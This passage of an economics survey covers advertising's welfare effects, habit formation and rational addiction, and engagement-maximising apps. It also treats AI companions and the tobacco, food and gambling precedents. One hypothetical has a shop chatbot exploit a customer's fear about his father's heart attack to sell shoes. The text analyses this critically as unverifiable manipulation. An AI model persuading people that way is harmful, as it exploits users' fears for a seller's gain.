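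Fisher and McGowan (1979), in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on the article, objected that this method leaves out the pleasure that advertising provides. Each of the four original units is worth $2 more to its buyer after the campaign. Dixit and Norman's method leaves out this $8 because it applies the same tastes before and after, so it finds a gain of $0.50 instead of $8.50. If the campaign does make the product more enjoyable, the company may advertise too little. It would refuse to pay $10 for such a campaign, although the total surplus would rise by $3.50.

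Carl Shapiro (1980), in another comment titled *Advertising and Welfare*, raised a separate objection about who gets the goods. Suppose that each unit goes to a different buyer, and that the campaign changes nobody's tastes but reaches two people who had never heard of the product and who value it at between $10 and $12. Demand would shift exactly as in the example. Dixit and Norman's calculation by the new tastes assumes that the first four units went to the people who value them most, including these two. But these two had nothing before the campaign, so the true gain is $8.50.

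Numbers can also illustrate Quiggin's point. Demand reflects only how much better off people are with the product than without it, so the campaign could produce the same $2 shift by making everyone who lacks the product feel $2 worse. Buying it would return the five buyers to the value they got from it before the campaign, and the total surplus would be $22.50, as in the first row of the table. Everyone who saw the advertisement but didn't buy would also be $2 worse off. Fisher and McGowan are right that the direct effects of advertising should count, but those effects can be harmful as well as pleasant.

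### What conventional advertising achieves

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, measured how television advertising affects the sales of 288 established brands of packaged goods in the United States. Firms advertise most when and where they expect to sell most, so simply comparing sales at different levels of advertising would be misleading. But much airtime is sold in bulk and well in advance, so the exact week and city in which an advertisement runs depends partly on which slots happen to be available. The researchers used this chance variation to estimate the effect, after allowing for the season and for lasting differences between stores. As a check, they compared neighbouring counties that lay in different television markets and so received different amounts of advertising.

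The effects were small. For the median brand, 10 per cent more advertising raised sales by about 0.14 per cent, counting later purchases as well as immediate ones. For two thirds of the brands, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Earlier reviews of published studies reported average effects more than six times this study's mean, possibly because journals are more likely to publish striking results. In an older set of experiments, which randomly varied the advertisements households received in the 1980s, the effect was about twice as large as in the new study.

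Shapiro and colleagues also estimated that more than 80 per cent of the brands lost money on an average week's advertising. Only about a third gained from their advertising as a whole, though many of these estimates were uncertain. Managers may overrate advertising because they misread their own sales data, or because admitting a failed campaign would damage their careers. This undermines Galbraith's use of advertising budgets as evidence that advertising works.

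The study does not show that advertising is powerless. It covers familiar brands, whose customers have often already seen hundreds of their advertisements. An unknown product may gain much more from advertising. If rivals' campaigns cancel each other out, each brand may also need to advertise just to keep its market share.

For wants, it matters more whether advertising increases total consumption of a product or only moves customers between brands. Jean-Jacques Lambin examined 107 brands in Western Europe, mostly during the 1960s. He found that a brand's advertising raised its own sales and reduced its rivals' sales, and that rivals often responded by advertising more, but he found only limited evidence that the whole market grew. Other studies that Bagwell reviews found that the effect varies by industry, with advertising increasing total sales of oranges and cars in the United States but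 not of instant coffee in Britain. Studies of a single industry can't test Galbraith's larger claim about the combined effect of all advertising.

The effect of a campaign usually fades within a year, but attachment to a brand can last for decades. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied this attachment in people who had moved between American states. They combined the life histories of about 38,000 households with their purchase records in 238 product categories. A person who moves immediately faces different prices, displays and advertisements but keeps her past experience.

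About 60 per cent of the difference in brand choice between the old state and the new one disappeared as soon as people moved. Suppose the leading coffee brand has 70 per cent of purchases in the state a woman leaves and 50 per cent in the state she moves to. On average, the brand's share of purchases by someone like her would fall immediately from 70 to 58 per cent, then take more than 20 years to fall to 54. Some difference remained even 50 years after a move.

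These attachments mattered more in categories with heavy advertising. Bronnenberg and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that advertising caused them, and they also found considerable persistence in categories with little advertising. Habit probably explains much of it. Their measure also includes what people have learned about a brand, so a lasting attachment need not be strictly a taste. Still, a campaign that gets someone to try a brand at twenty might affect what she buys at forty, which studies that follow sales for a year would miss.

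*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people mind online advertising, using a long-running experiment in which Facebook withheld advertisements from the newsfeeds of a random group of users. The researchers measured how much people would have to be paid to give up Facebook, with real payments at stake. Among 53,083 users, those with and without advertisements valued Facebook about equally. In the 2024 version, the median value was $31.95 a month, and the results ruled out a median loss from advertising of more than about a tenth of that.

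By Becker and Murphy's test, the advertisements were close to neutral for the typical user. Either they bothered people very little, or their usefulness made up for the annoyance. The experiment doesn't show whether people were better off for buying what they saw advertised. A user who found the advertisements pleasant and spent $300 on a useless gadget would still count as someone who did not mind them.

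### A message written for one person

These measurements mostly concern cases where many people received the same message. Shapiro and colleagues leave open whether advertising targeted at individuals would be more profitable. A chatbot can go beyond targeting by writing a new message for each customer and changing it during the conversation.

A fifty-year-old man might ask a shop's chatbot about running shoes. It tells him which pair comes in the wide fitting he needs and plans a riverside route that makes running in them more enjoyable. Because he has mentioned his father's heart attack, it also says that men who give up running at his age seldom start again. The fitting is information, and the route complements the shoes. The remark about his age plays on his fear, and he can't easily check it. He buys the shoes, and neither he nor the shop can tell which part of the conversation led him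 to buy them.

Nelson's theory partly fits this case, because a seller that knows the man's feet and habits can match him with a product far better than a television commercial could. The theory also holds that heavy spending on a public campaign can signal that a company is efficient and expects to keep its customers, but that no longer applies when a message costs a fraction of a cent. The quality of the match also depends on the seller's motives. If the chatbot recommends the shoes with the highest profit margin, its recommendation is no evidence that they suit him.

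The complementary theory's best example doesn't apply here, because a watch can bring its owner prestige only if other people have seen the advertising too, and nobody else sees a private message. The user may still enjoy the conversation, and many people pay for chatbots, but paying for a useful assistant doesn't show that she would pay for the sales talk inside it. As in Kaldor's problem, she gets the advice and the advertising together and can't choose how much of each to take, and she can't bargain over the advertising if she doesn't notice it.

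Carl Shapiro's objection to Dixit and Norman's method concerns how goods are divided among buyers, so it does not apply when the method is used for a single customer. Dixit and Norman's conclusion that there is too much persuasion then depends on how the shop sets its prices. If the shop charges everyone the same, persuading one more man will hardly change what he pays, so their argument gives no reason to expect too much persuasion. If the shop can set a price for him alone, it can make him keener and then charge him more for shoes he would have bought anyway.

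The persuasive view deserves more weight here than it does for most television advertising. A seller that tries different wordings on each customer and keeps whatever leads to a purchase has no reason to prefer true or pleasant messages unless they also sell better. Sometimes they do, because a shop that hopes to sell a customer another pair of shoes next year loses business by recommending shoes that hurt his feet. This incentive protects him less when he is buying something once, such as a funeral plan, or something whose faults take years to appear.

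## Habits, addiction and products that maximise use

Advertising mostly tries to change what people want before they buy, but a product can also change what they want while they use it. A man who plays a puzzle game every evening in January may be keener to play it in February, even if he never sees an advertisement for it. Economists call this habit formation: past consumption raises the value of present consumption. Many habits are good for people. Someone who practises the piano, for example, comes to enjoy playing more. Other habits leave people spending hours on something they would rather do less. A company that records only how long people use its product may not know which kind of habit it is encouraging.

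### Rational addiction

Before writing about advertising, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy explained addiction without assuming that people's underlying tastes change. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), they argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan.

In their model, a person's satisfaction at any moment depends on how much of the addictive good he uses, what else he consumes, and his stock of past use. Each use adds to the stock, which fades at a steady rate. Suppose half of it fades each week and a man plays a game for ten hours a week. His stock builds towards 20. If he then stops, it falls to 10 after a week and 5 after two.

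A larger stock makes another hour of play more valuable to him. If the good is harmful, a larger stock also lowers his overall satisfaction, much as a heavy drinker gets less from each glass than he used to. A rational person counts the full price of an hour's play as what he pays for it plus the money value of the harm it will do him later.

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads them to use more later, which they term adjacent complementarity. This happens when a larger stock of past use raises the value of another use by more than it raises the full price. In the simplest version of the model, the condition is (s + 2f)a > b, where s is the rate at which the person discounts the future, f is the rate at which the stock fades, a is how much an extra unit of stock adds to the value of another use, and b is how quickly the harm from each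 extra unit grows. Impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions because they give less weight to future harm. If the effect is strong enough, a person slightly below a critical level of past use drifts towards giving up, while someone slightly above it drifts towards heavy use. The same reasoning explains why people who end a strong addiction tend to stop abruptly.

The theory also predicts that people will respond to a price rise before it happens. Suppose a company announces in June that its game will cost twice as much from December. If the man keeps playing as before, he will reach December with a strong habit that is expensive to satisfy, so he starts cutting back in June. Someone who never looked ahead would not cut back until the price rose.

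Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because something else, such as a divorce, has made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still if someone prevented them from using the good. On this view, an addict's choices maximise his welfare in the circumstances, and the government has no reason to discourage those choices unless they harm other people. But this conclusion assumes that he sticks to a plan he would endorse at every stage. The model also allows for someone who ignores the future completely, and Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether such a person should count as rational.

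### Self-control and the internality

A woman might decide on Monday to stop watching videos at eleven each night and still be watching at one on Tuesday night. In Becker and Murphy's model she would change her plan only if her circumstances changed. Gruber and Kőszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), kept the stock of past use but let people give extra weight to the present. At any moment, a person in their model tries to maximise

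U₀ + β(δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …)

where U₀ is her satisfaction now, U₁ and U₂ are her satisfaction in later periods, and δ is her ordinary patience. When β is less than 1, it reduces the weight of everything after the present by the same proportion. She can then be patient in choosing between next week and the week after, but impatient in choosing between today and tomorrow.

Suppose an hour of late-night videos gives a viewer 10 units of satisfaction now but takes away 12 tomorrow, when she will be tired. She counts anything in the future at 0.7 of its value, so the loss seems to be only 8.4 and she watches. If someone had asked her the day before whether she wanted to watch, she would have refused, because both the pleasure and the tiredness would have been in the future and she would have counted them as 7 and 8.4.

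An internality is a cost that a person imposes on her future self and ignores when choosing. Here it is 3.6, the difference between the full cost of 12 and the apparent cost of 8.4. A tax of 3.6, which she pays as she watches, raises the apparent cost to 12, and she turns the videos off. She would still watch an hour that gave her 13, as she would have chosen in advance. Without the tax, each hour leaves her 2 units worse off, which is less than the internality because she gets 10 units of enjoyment from it. The same tax would harm a neighbour who has no trouble with self-control and gets 13 from the hour. She already counts the full cost of 12, so the tax would raise it to 15.6 and she would stop watching.

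Gruber and Kőszegi applied their model to cigarettes and valued the years of life lost to smoking at about $30 a pack. Even with a β of 0.9, the simple calculation gives a tax of about $3. Smokers who know their own weakness need a lower tax, which Gruber and Kőszegi estimated at $1 or more, because they already smoke less today to make tomorrow's temptation easier to resist. Gruber and Kőszegi judged welfare by a person's long-run preferences, because she would vote by these if asked today about a tax starting tomorrow.

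Purchases alone are weak evidence of which theory is right. Gruber and Kőszegi found that pregnant women in American states smoked less once legislators had passed a tax increase, even before it took effect. Both Becker and Murphy's model and Gruber and Kőszegi's own model predict this. They differ on whether people will fail to carry out their plans, and on whether people will pay to restrict their own later choices. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking in five years' time, but only 31 per cent of them had quit by then.

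### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) used an experiment to test for both habit formation and self-control problems in phone use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers call all of this social media use.

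To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. In this group, 89 per cent set limits, though a person without self-control problems would have little reason to block an app she could simply close. Their average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

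Allcott and colleagues then used these results to estimate a model of the participants' choices. They concluded that self-control problems, which habit formation made worse, accounted for an average of 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. The figure varied widely, from below 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants to above 100 for 13 per cent. *Digital Addiction* (2021), the paper in which they first reported the experiment, also found signs that people pay little attention to habit formation and only partly recognise their self-control problems. These findings are hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's model, in which addicts take both the habit and its future harms into account.

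The estimated welfare loss is small, at $4.62 a person over three weeks, or about 28 cents for each hour of excess use. As with the late-night videos, people enjoy much of the time they later wish they had spent differently. The loss totals about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the value that a single platform provides range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. So a product can cause a lot of overuse and still benefit its users overall.

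Paying people to cut down also improved their reported well-being, but only by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. The effects on happiness, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were volunteers during the first year of the pandemic, before short videos had spread across the platforms. The researchers also guided them through setting their limits, and people who had to find a similar tool in a settings menu would probably use it less.

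### Why maximising engagement can lower welfare

A company might encourage its users to overuse its product even if it cared only about their happiness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

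In their model, a user watches a series of videos. Each one appeals to an impulsive part of her mind with probability p, and if it does, she goes straight on to the next. Otherwise a more thoughtful part of her mind decides whether to continue. The thoughtful part wants N videos on average, each worth v, and gets no value from any beyond that. Every video takes time that she could have spent on something worth w.

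Once she has had enough, she can't leave until a video fails to tempt her. She therefore watches p/(1 − p) extra videos on average, so her engagement and her net benefit are:

- videos watched = N + p/(1 − p)
- net benefit = N(v − w) − w × p/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 3 and w is 1. The table gives the averages for four versions of her feed.

| Version of the feed | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Videos watched | Net benefit |
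|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer, p = 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to leave, p = 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Harder still to leave, p = 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

The company can count the videos she watches but can't observe her net benefit. If a change to the feed raises the count from five to nine, her benefit may have nearly doubled or fallen by almost half. A company that treats viewing time as a revealed preference will think it has done equally well in both cases. If it keeps making the feed harder to leave, the count keeps rising until p reaches about 0.91. Beyond that point she expects opening the app to leave her worse off, so she suddenly stops using it, despite having been one of its heaviest users.

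Kleinberg and colleagues accept that a tempting video can be good for the user. A funnier video may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching, so that engagement and welfare rise together for a while before they diverge. They also prove that if the feed with the most engagement is worse for the user than the best one available, its videos are more tempting, or they hold her interest for longer while each is worth less to her. An example of the second case is a long series of lessons on a repair that one short video could have explained. Engagement is a good guide to welfare if no video is very tempting and all are worth about the same.

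The model leaves out habit formation because it assumes that watching today doesn't affect what the user wants tomorrow. It also assumes that she can judge, on average, whether a visit will be worthwhile. Allcott and colleagues found that people consistently underestimated their future use, so real users may keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off. A company that earns money from each minute of viewing has less reason than the kindly host to find out whether this is happening.

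### AI companions

A chatbot can encourage repeated use by being friendly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the numbers a language model computes as it processes text, making versions that differed in how much they acted as if they wanted a relationship with the user. These ranged from one that joked, expressed emotion and talked about itself to one that was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

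In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than those that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. People also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They came to feel less understood by the chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

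People can therefore come to want a companion more while liking it less. Companies that build chatbots based on ratings after a first conversation would overestimate how much people like a friendly version a month later. The effects were modest, though, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The trial also fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so it doesn't show how many would have used it more than they intended. Both liking and attachment peaked at moderate friendliness, not with the most relationship-seeking version.

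Another trial provides evidence against the idea that companions are especially addictive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or play word games for three weeks. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on people's loneliness or their relationships with others, and four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. People who wanted social connection treated the chatbot as more human, and those who treated it that way reported larger effects on how they dealt with other people. But the average effect on people assigned to a companion may be a poor guide to its effect on the few who would choose to spend every evening with one.

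### Products that users wish did not exist

A product can also make a person worse off without any failure of self-control. Suppose a student's friends start arranging everything on one app. She dislikes the app but joins because she would otherwise miss their plans. Her decision is sensible, and a time limit wouldn't solve her problem. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap in *Product market traps in social media*.

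They tested for it with more than 1,000 American college students, using choices that could involve real money. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question but told her that all the other participants at her university would also be asked to leave. Finally, they asked how much she would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants there, including herself, leave together.

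| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To a user, while other students stay | $55 | $47 |
| To a user, with fewer other students on it | $39 | $37 |
| To a user, compared with everyone leaving | −$24 | −$6 |
| To users and non-users together, compared with everyone leaving | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to leave while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. Among users who wished the platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. Only 5 per cent of participants said they would prefer a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

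The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where just under half of users put a negative value on the platform's presence. Students on a campus may also feel more pressure to join than older people do, and four weeks without an app on one campus is not the same as a world without it. But the experiment reveals a problem with the usual way of valuing platforms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued Facebook by what people would need to be paid to give it up while their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that such measures take everyone else's use as given. They count a student's relief at not being left out as a benefit of the product, even though the product created the risk of being left out.

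The first welfare theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people affect one another only through prices. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product, for instance by making it harder for them to see account holders' posts. Quiggin's discontented car owner was in a similar position, since the advertisement made him less satisfied with his old car without improving the new one.

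### Telling value from compulsion

People may use a product heavily because it is very good. A man who can't leave his house may watch videos for six hours a day because they are the best thing available to him. A habit doesn't prove that the product is bad, because it may reflect learning, as it does with playing the piano. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, about 42 per cent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better. Neither critics nor companies can tell from hours of use alone whether a product harms or benefits the people who use it.

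Demand for limits is better evidence. The man at home wouldn't pay for an app that stopped him after two hours, whereas someone who wants to stop and can't might be glad of it. But people who don't foresee their own weakness won't ask for a limit, so low demand doesn't prove that there is no problem. Making people wait before they can override a limit also helps. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, some participants had to wait two, five or twenty minutes. If someone no longer wants to continue after two minutes, they were probably responding to a passing temptation.

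Researchers can also compare how long people planned to use a product with how long they actually used it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the difference is exactly the number of extra videos. A company could ask users after each session whether they were glad they had spent the time. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the videos are probably worth watching but hard to stop watching. Minimising regret is not a good goal in itself, because people who never open the app have no regret about using it.

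Allcott and colleagues suggest testing a single feature, such as videos that start automatically, by asking how much time users would choose in advance to spend on the product. Enjoyable and addictive features both increase use today, but an enjoyable feature should make people want to allow themselves more time in future, while an addictive one should make them want to restrict it. This test would not detect a collective trap, in which people stay on a product because others do. Detecting one requires asking people to value everyone's leaving as well as their own.

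All these methods compare a person's use with her own considered wishes, so they can miss a change in those wishes. Suppose that after a year with an AI companion, a woman plans to talk to it for three hours every night, does so, and never regrets it. She would not pay for a limit on her use. To find out whether the companion had changed what people like her want, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who had never used one. They would then still have to decide whether to judge her use by what she wants now or by what she wanted a year ago.

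## Tobacco, processed food and gambling as precedents

Long before apps existed, critics accused cigarette makers, food companies and casinos of selling products that people couldn't stop using. Courts and researchers have since examined all three industries, so their histories can be used to test Hayek's claim that no producer can deliberately determine what consumers will want. The evidence against his claim is strongest for cigarettes. Research shows that the way companies make food affects how much people eat, though scientists still disagree about whether food is addictive. Gambling seriously harms a small group of players, who supply much of the industry's revenue.

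### Cigarettes

Nicotine from a cigarette reaches the brain within seconds. The brain adapts to regular doses, so a smoker who stops becomes irritable and finds it hard to concentrate. The next cigarette relieves the discomfort that earlier ones caused, so the smoker is paying partly to feel the way a non-smoker feels all day.

In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), the federal judge Gladys Kessler found after a nine-month trial that the main American tobacco companies had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, while publicly denying it. The companies' own documents were the main evidence. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer had written that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". The companies also sold "light" cigarettes with tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and lowered the tar readings on testing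 machines. Smokers covered the holes or inhaled more deeply, and took in about as much nicotine as before.

Kessler also found that the companies had marketed to teenagers. Most adult smokers start before they are 18, and a 1981 Philip Morris report described teenagers as the regular customers of the future. In a 1991 study of children aged three to six, Paul Fischer and colleagues tested how far such marketing reached. Among the six-year-olds, 91 per cent matched Joe Camel, a cartoon character in cigarette advertisements, with a picture of a cigarette, though this doesn't show that they wanted to smoke.

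Cigarette advertising only had to get people to try the product, because smoking itself creates the lasting want. Rothbard argued that buyers test an advertiser's claims by using what they buy, but with cigarettes that test comes too late to protect them.

In 1965 about 42 per cent of American adults smoked, and by 2023 about 11 per cent did. Health warnings, taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free laws and lawsuits overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The evidence is best for taxes. In rich countries a 10 per cent rise in price reduces consumption by roughly 4 per cent, and young people usually respond more. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka (2000), in *The effect of tobacco advertising bans on tobacco consumption*, compared 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive bans reduced smoking while partial ones had little or no effect, probably because companies moved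 their spending to media that were still legal. The American ban on broadcast advertising in 1971 also ended the anti-smoking messages that stations had been obliged to carry for free. Cigarette consumption per person, which had been falling, rose for a few years afterwards.

For decades tobacco companies defeated almost every smoker who sued them, often by arguing that the smoker had chosen to smoke. In the 1990s American states avoided this defence by suing for what smoking had cost their public health programmes. The companies settled in 1998 for more than $200 billion. The agreement banned tobacco advertising on billboards and public transport and restricted sponsorship (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). The largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed, so the settlement also worked like a tax.

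These measures were partly in line with what many smokers wanted. In a 2015 government survey, 68 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to stop, but only about 7 per cent had recently done so. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2005) found that in places where cigarette taxes rose, the people most likely to smoke reported being happier. Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, which assumes that smokers already choose well, predicts that a tax would make them less happy by taking their money.

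### Processed food

People have to eat, so high sales of a food are poor evidence that its maker has created a craving. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), Kevin Hall and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of processing. Ultra-processed foods, such as packaged biscuits and chicken nuggets, are industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the meals offered on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

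People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the other. They rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, which suggests they didn't eat more simply because they liked the food more. So how much people eat may reveal little about how much they enjoy the food.

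The trial was small and short, and the food was free. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster. The solid parts of those meals had more calories per gram, because the researchers had put much of the added fibre into drinks. The food's softness and density may therefore explain the result without any craving. Companies also have other reasons to make food this way, since it is cheap and keeps well. In a longer British trial by Samuel Dicken and colleagues (2025), 55 adults spent eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, both following official nutritional advice. They lost weight on both, but about twice as much on the minimally processed one.

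In the 1980s, the tobacco companies Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds bought large food makers. Philip Morris bought General Foods and Kraft, and R. J. Reynolds bought Nabisco. *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system* (Tera Fazzino and colleagues, 2023) compared these companies' foods with similar ones from other makers. It classed a food as hyper-palatable if it combined fat, sugar, starch or salt in amounts that make it hard to stop eating. Between 1988 and 2001, foods from tobacco-owned brands were 80 per cent more likely to be high in both carbohydrates and salt by this measure, and 29 per cent more likely to be high in both fat and salt. By 2018 the difference had disappeared, and hyper-palatable foods were common whether or not a tobacco company had owned the brand.

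The study doesn't show that tobacco executives passed on a method for causing addiction, since their companies might have bought brands that already sold such foods. The evidence on children's drinks is more direct. Kim Nguyen and colleagues (2019) found documents in which tobacco companies took what they had learned about colours, flavours and marketing to children and applied it to drinks such as Kool-Aid and Hawaiian Punch.

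Ashley Gearhardt and Alexandra DiFeliceantonio argued in 2023 that highly processed foods meet the standards scientists used to classify tobacco as addictive, because people consume them compulsively, crave them, and find them strongly rewarding. Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues had argued in 2014 that "eating addiction" is a better term, because nobody had identified a substance in food that acts like nicotine. A 2025 brain-imaging study by Valerie Darcey and colleagues weakened the comparison with drugs. The 50 adults they scanned showed no significant average rise in dopamine, a chemical involved in the response to addictive drugs, after drinking an ultra-processed milkshake, although individual responses varied a great deal.

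Regulators can act on a product's design without settling this argument. The British government began taxing soft drinks according to their sugar content in 2018, and many companies cut the sugar to avoid the tax. David Pell and colleagues (2021) found that a year later, households were buying about 10 per cent less sugar in soft drinks, though the volume of drinks they bought had not fallen.

### Gambling machines and betting apps

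*Addiction by Design* (2012), by the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, draws on years of interviews with Las Vegas slot machine gamblers and the machines' designers. Many heavy players told her they had stopped playing to win and now played to stay in what they called the machine zone, where time, money and other people stopped mattering. A big win could annoy them because it interrupted the game.

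Designers helped them stay there. They replaced levers with buttons, coins with credits, and hard stools with comfortable chairs. Computer chips let them make losing spins look like near misses more often than the physical reels would. Casinos tracked individual players with loyalty cards and studied how long they stayed. A modern machine may also take a dollar bet spread across twenty lines, pay back 30 cents, and play music and flash lights as if the player had won. In a 2010 experiment by Mike Dixon and colleagues, novices' skin responses to these disguised losses were much like their responses to real wins.

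Faster betting increases a gambler's hourly losses because the casino keeps an average share of every bet. If a machine keeps an average of 8 cents from each dollar, someone who bets a dollar four times a minute loses an average of $19.20 an hour. At ten bets a minute, the average loss is $48 an hour, though the odds on each bet are the same.

Schüll's interviews show how the machines work on the people they affect most, but not how common such people are. In a 2010 inquiry, Australia's Productivity Commission, a government research body, estimated that problem gamblers made up less than 1 per cent of adults but accounted for about 40 per cent of spending on gaming machines, with a range for that share of 22 to 60 per cent. Even at the bottom of that range, an owner whose machines helped these players stop would lose a large part of his income.

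Sports betting let people gamble on their phones. After the US Supreme Court allowed states to legalise it in 2018, they did so at different times, so researchers could compare states that had legalised it with those that had not yet. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) found that average credit scores fell by only about 0.3 per cent after legalisation, but bankruptcies rose by roughly a quarter or more where people could bet online. A small average fall can therefore include severe losses for a few households.

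In *Gambling Away Stability* (2024), Scott Baker and colleagues followed the bank transactions of more than 230,000 households. Households that bet saved and invested less, and the money for betting did not come mainly from other gambling or entertainment. Those already short of money also had more overdrafts and credit card debt. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that bettors had simply switched to a form of entertainment they preferred.

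Limits on gambling machines can work. Norway removed its slot machines in 2007 and later allowed slower ones that required a personal card and capped losses. Surveys found little sign that players had switched to other games, and fewer people called the gambling helpline. In 2019 Britain cut the maximum stake on electronic machines in betting shops from £100 to £2. Online betting is harder to limit, because a player who reaches one company's cap can open an account with another.

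### What made these products profitable

All three industries sell a quick reward, and much of the downside comes later. The same is true of many harmless pleasures, such as coffee. This pattern becomes more dangerous when a company also adjusts its product based on what keeps people using it. Cigarette makers tested blends and filters, food companies tested recipes on panels of tasters, and casinos recorded play on each machine. They didn't need to understand why a change worked, only to see that it brought people back.

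Heavy users then make the result very profitable. Suppose an app has 100 users and earns 10 cents from each hour of use. Ninety-five use it for an hour a week, and the other five for 40 hours each. Those five account for 200 of the 295 hours, and so for 68 per cent of revenue. If a new feature helps them cut back to 20 hours each, the app loses a third of its revenue, though the other 95 users may not notice any change. Such a company can truthfully report that nearly all its customers use its product moderately, while making most of its money from those who don't.

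Industries in this position have also paid to raise doubts about the harm their products do. In 1954 American cigarette companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers, disputing the evidence linking smoking to cancer and promising to fund research. A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo called doubt the company's product. Cristin Kearns and colleagues (2016) showed that the sugar industry had paid Harvard researchers for a 1967 review that played down sugar's role in heart disease. Casinos have funded research on problem gambling, and Schüll criticises much of it for attributing the problem to the player and ignoring the machine. But not all doubt comes from industry. Hall, whose food trial is among the best evidence against ultra-processed food, also worked on the milkshake study that found no clear effect on dopamine.

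### The tobacco argument in court

Lawyers have recently tried to extend the tobacco cases to food, social media and chatbots. They argue that a company can be liable for how it designed its product and what it knew, even if the customer chose to use it.

The argument has so far failed with food. Bryce Martinez, a young man with type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease, sued Kraft Heinz, PepsiCo and other companies, blaming them for his illnesses and comparing the food industry to Big Tobacco. *‘Woefully deficient’ case over UPFs again refused by Phila. judge* (O’Brien, 2026) calls the suit the first of its kind. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed it permanently in mid-2026. *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the judge found Martinez could not show that the companies' products had caused his illnesses. San Francisco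 has kept a separate case against food companies in state court (O’Brien, 2026, *Judge denies San Francisco’s $83K request in UPF suit*), but has not yet won a ruling on whether they are liable.

Plaintiffs have done better against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment. American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on the platforms' own features, such as autoplay. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies have appealed.

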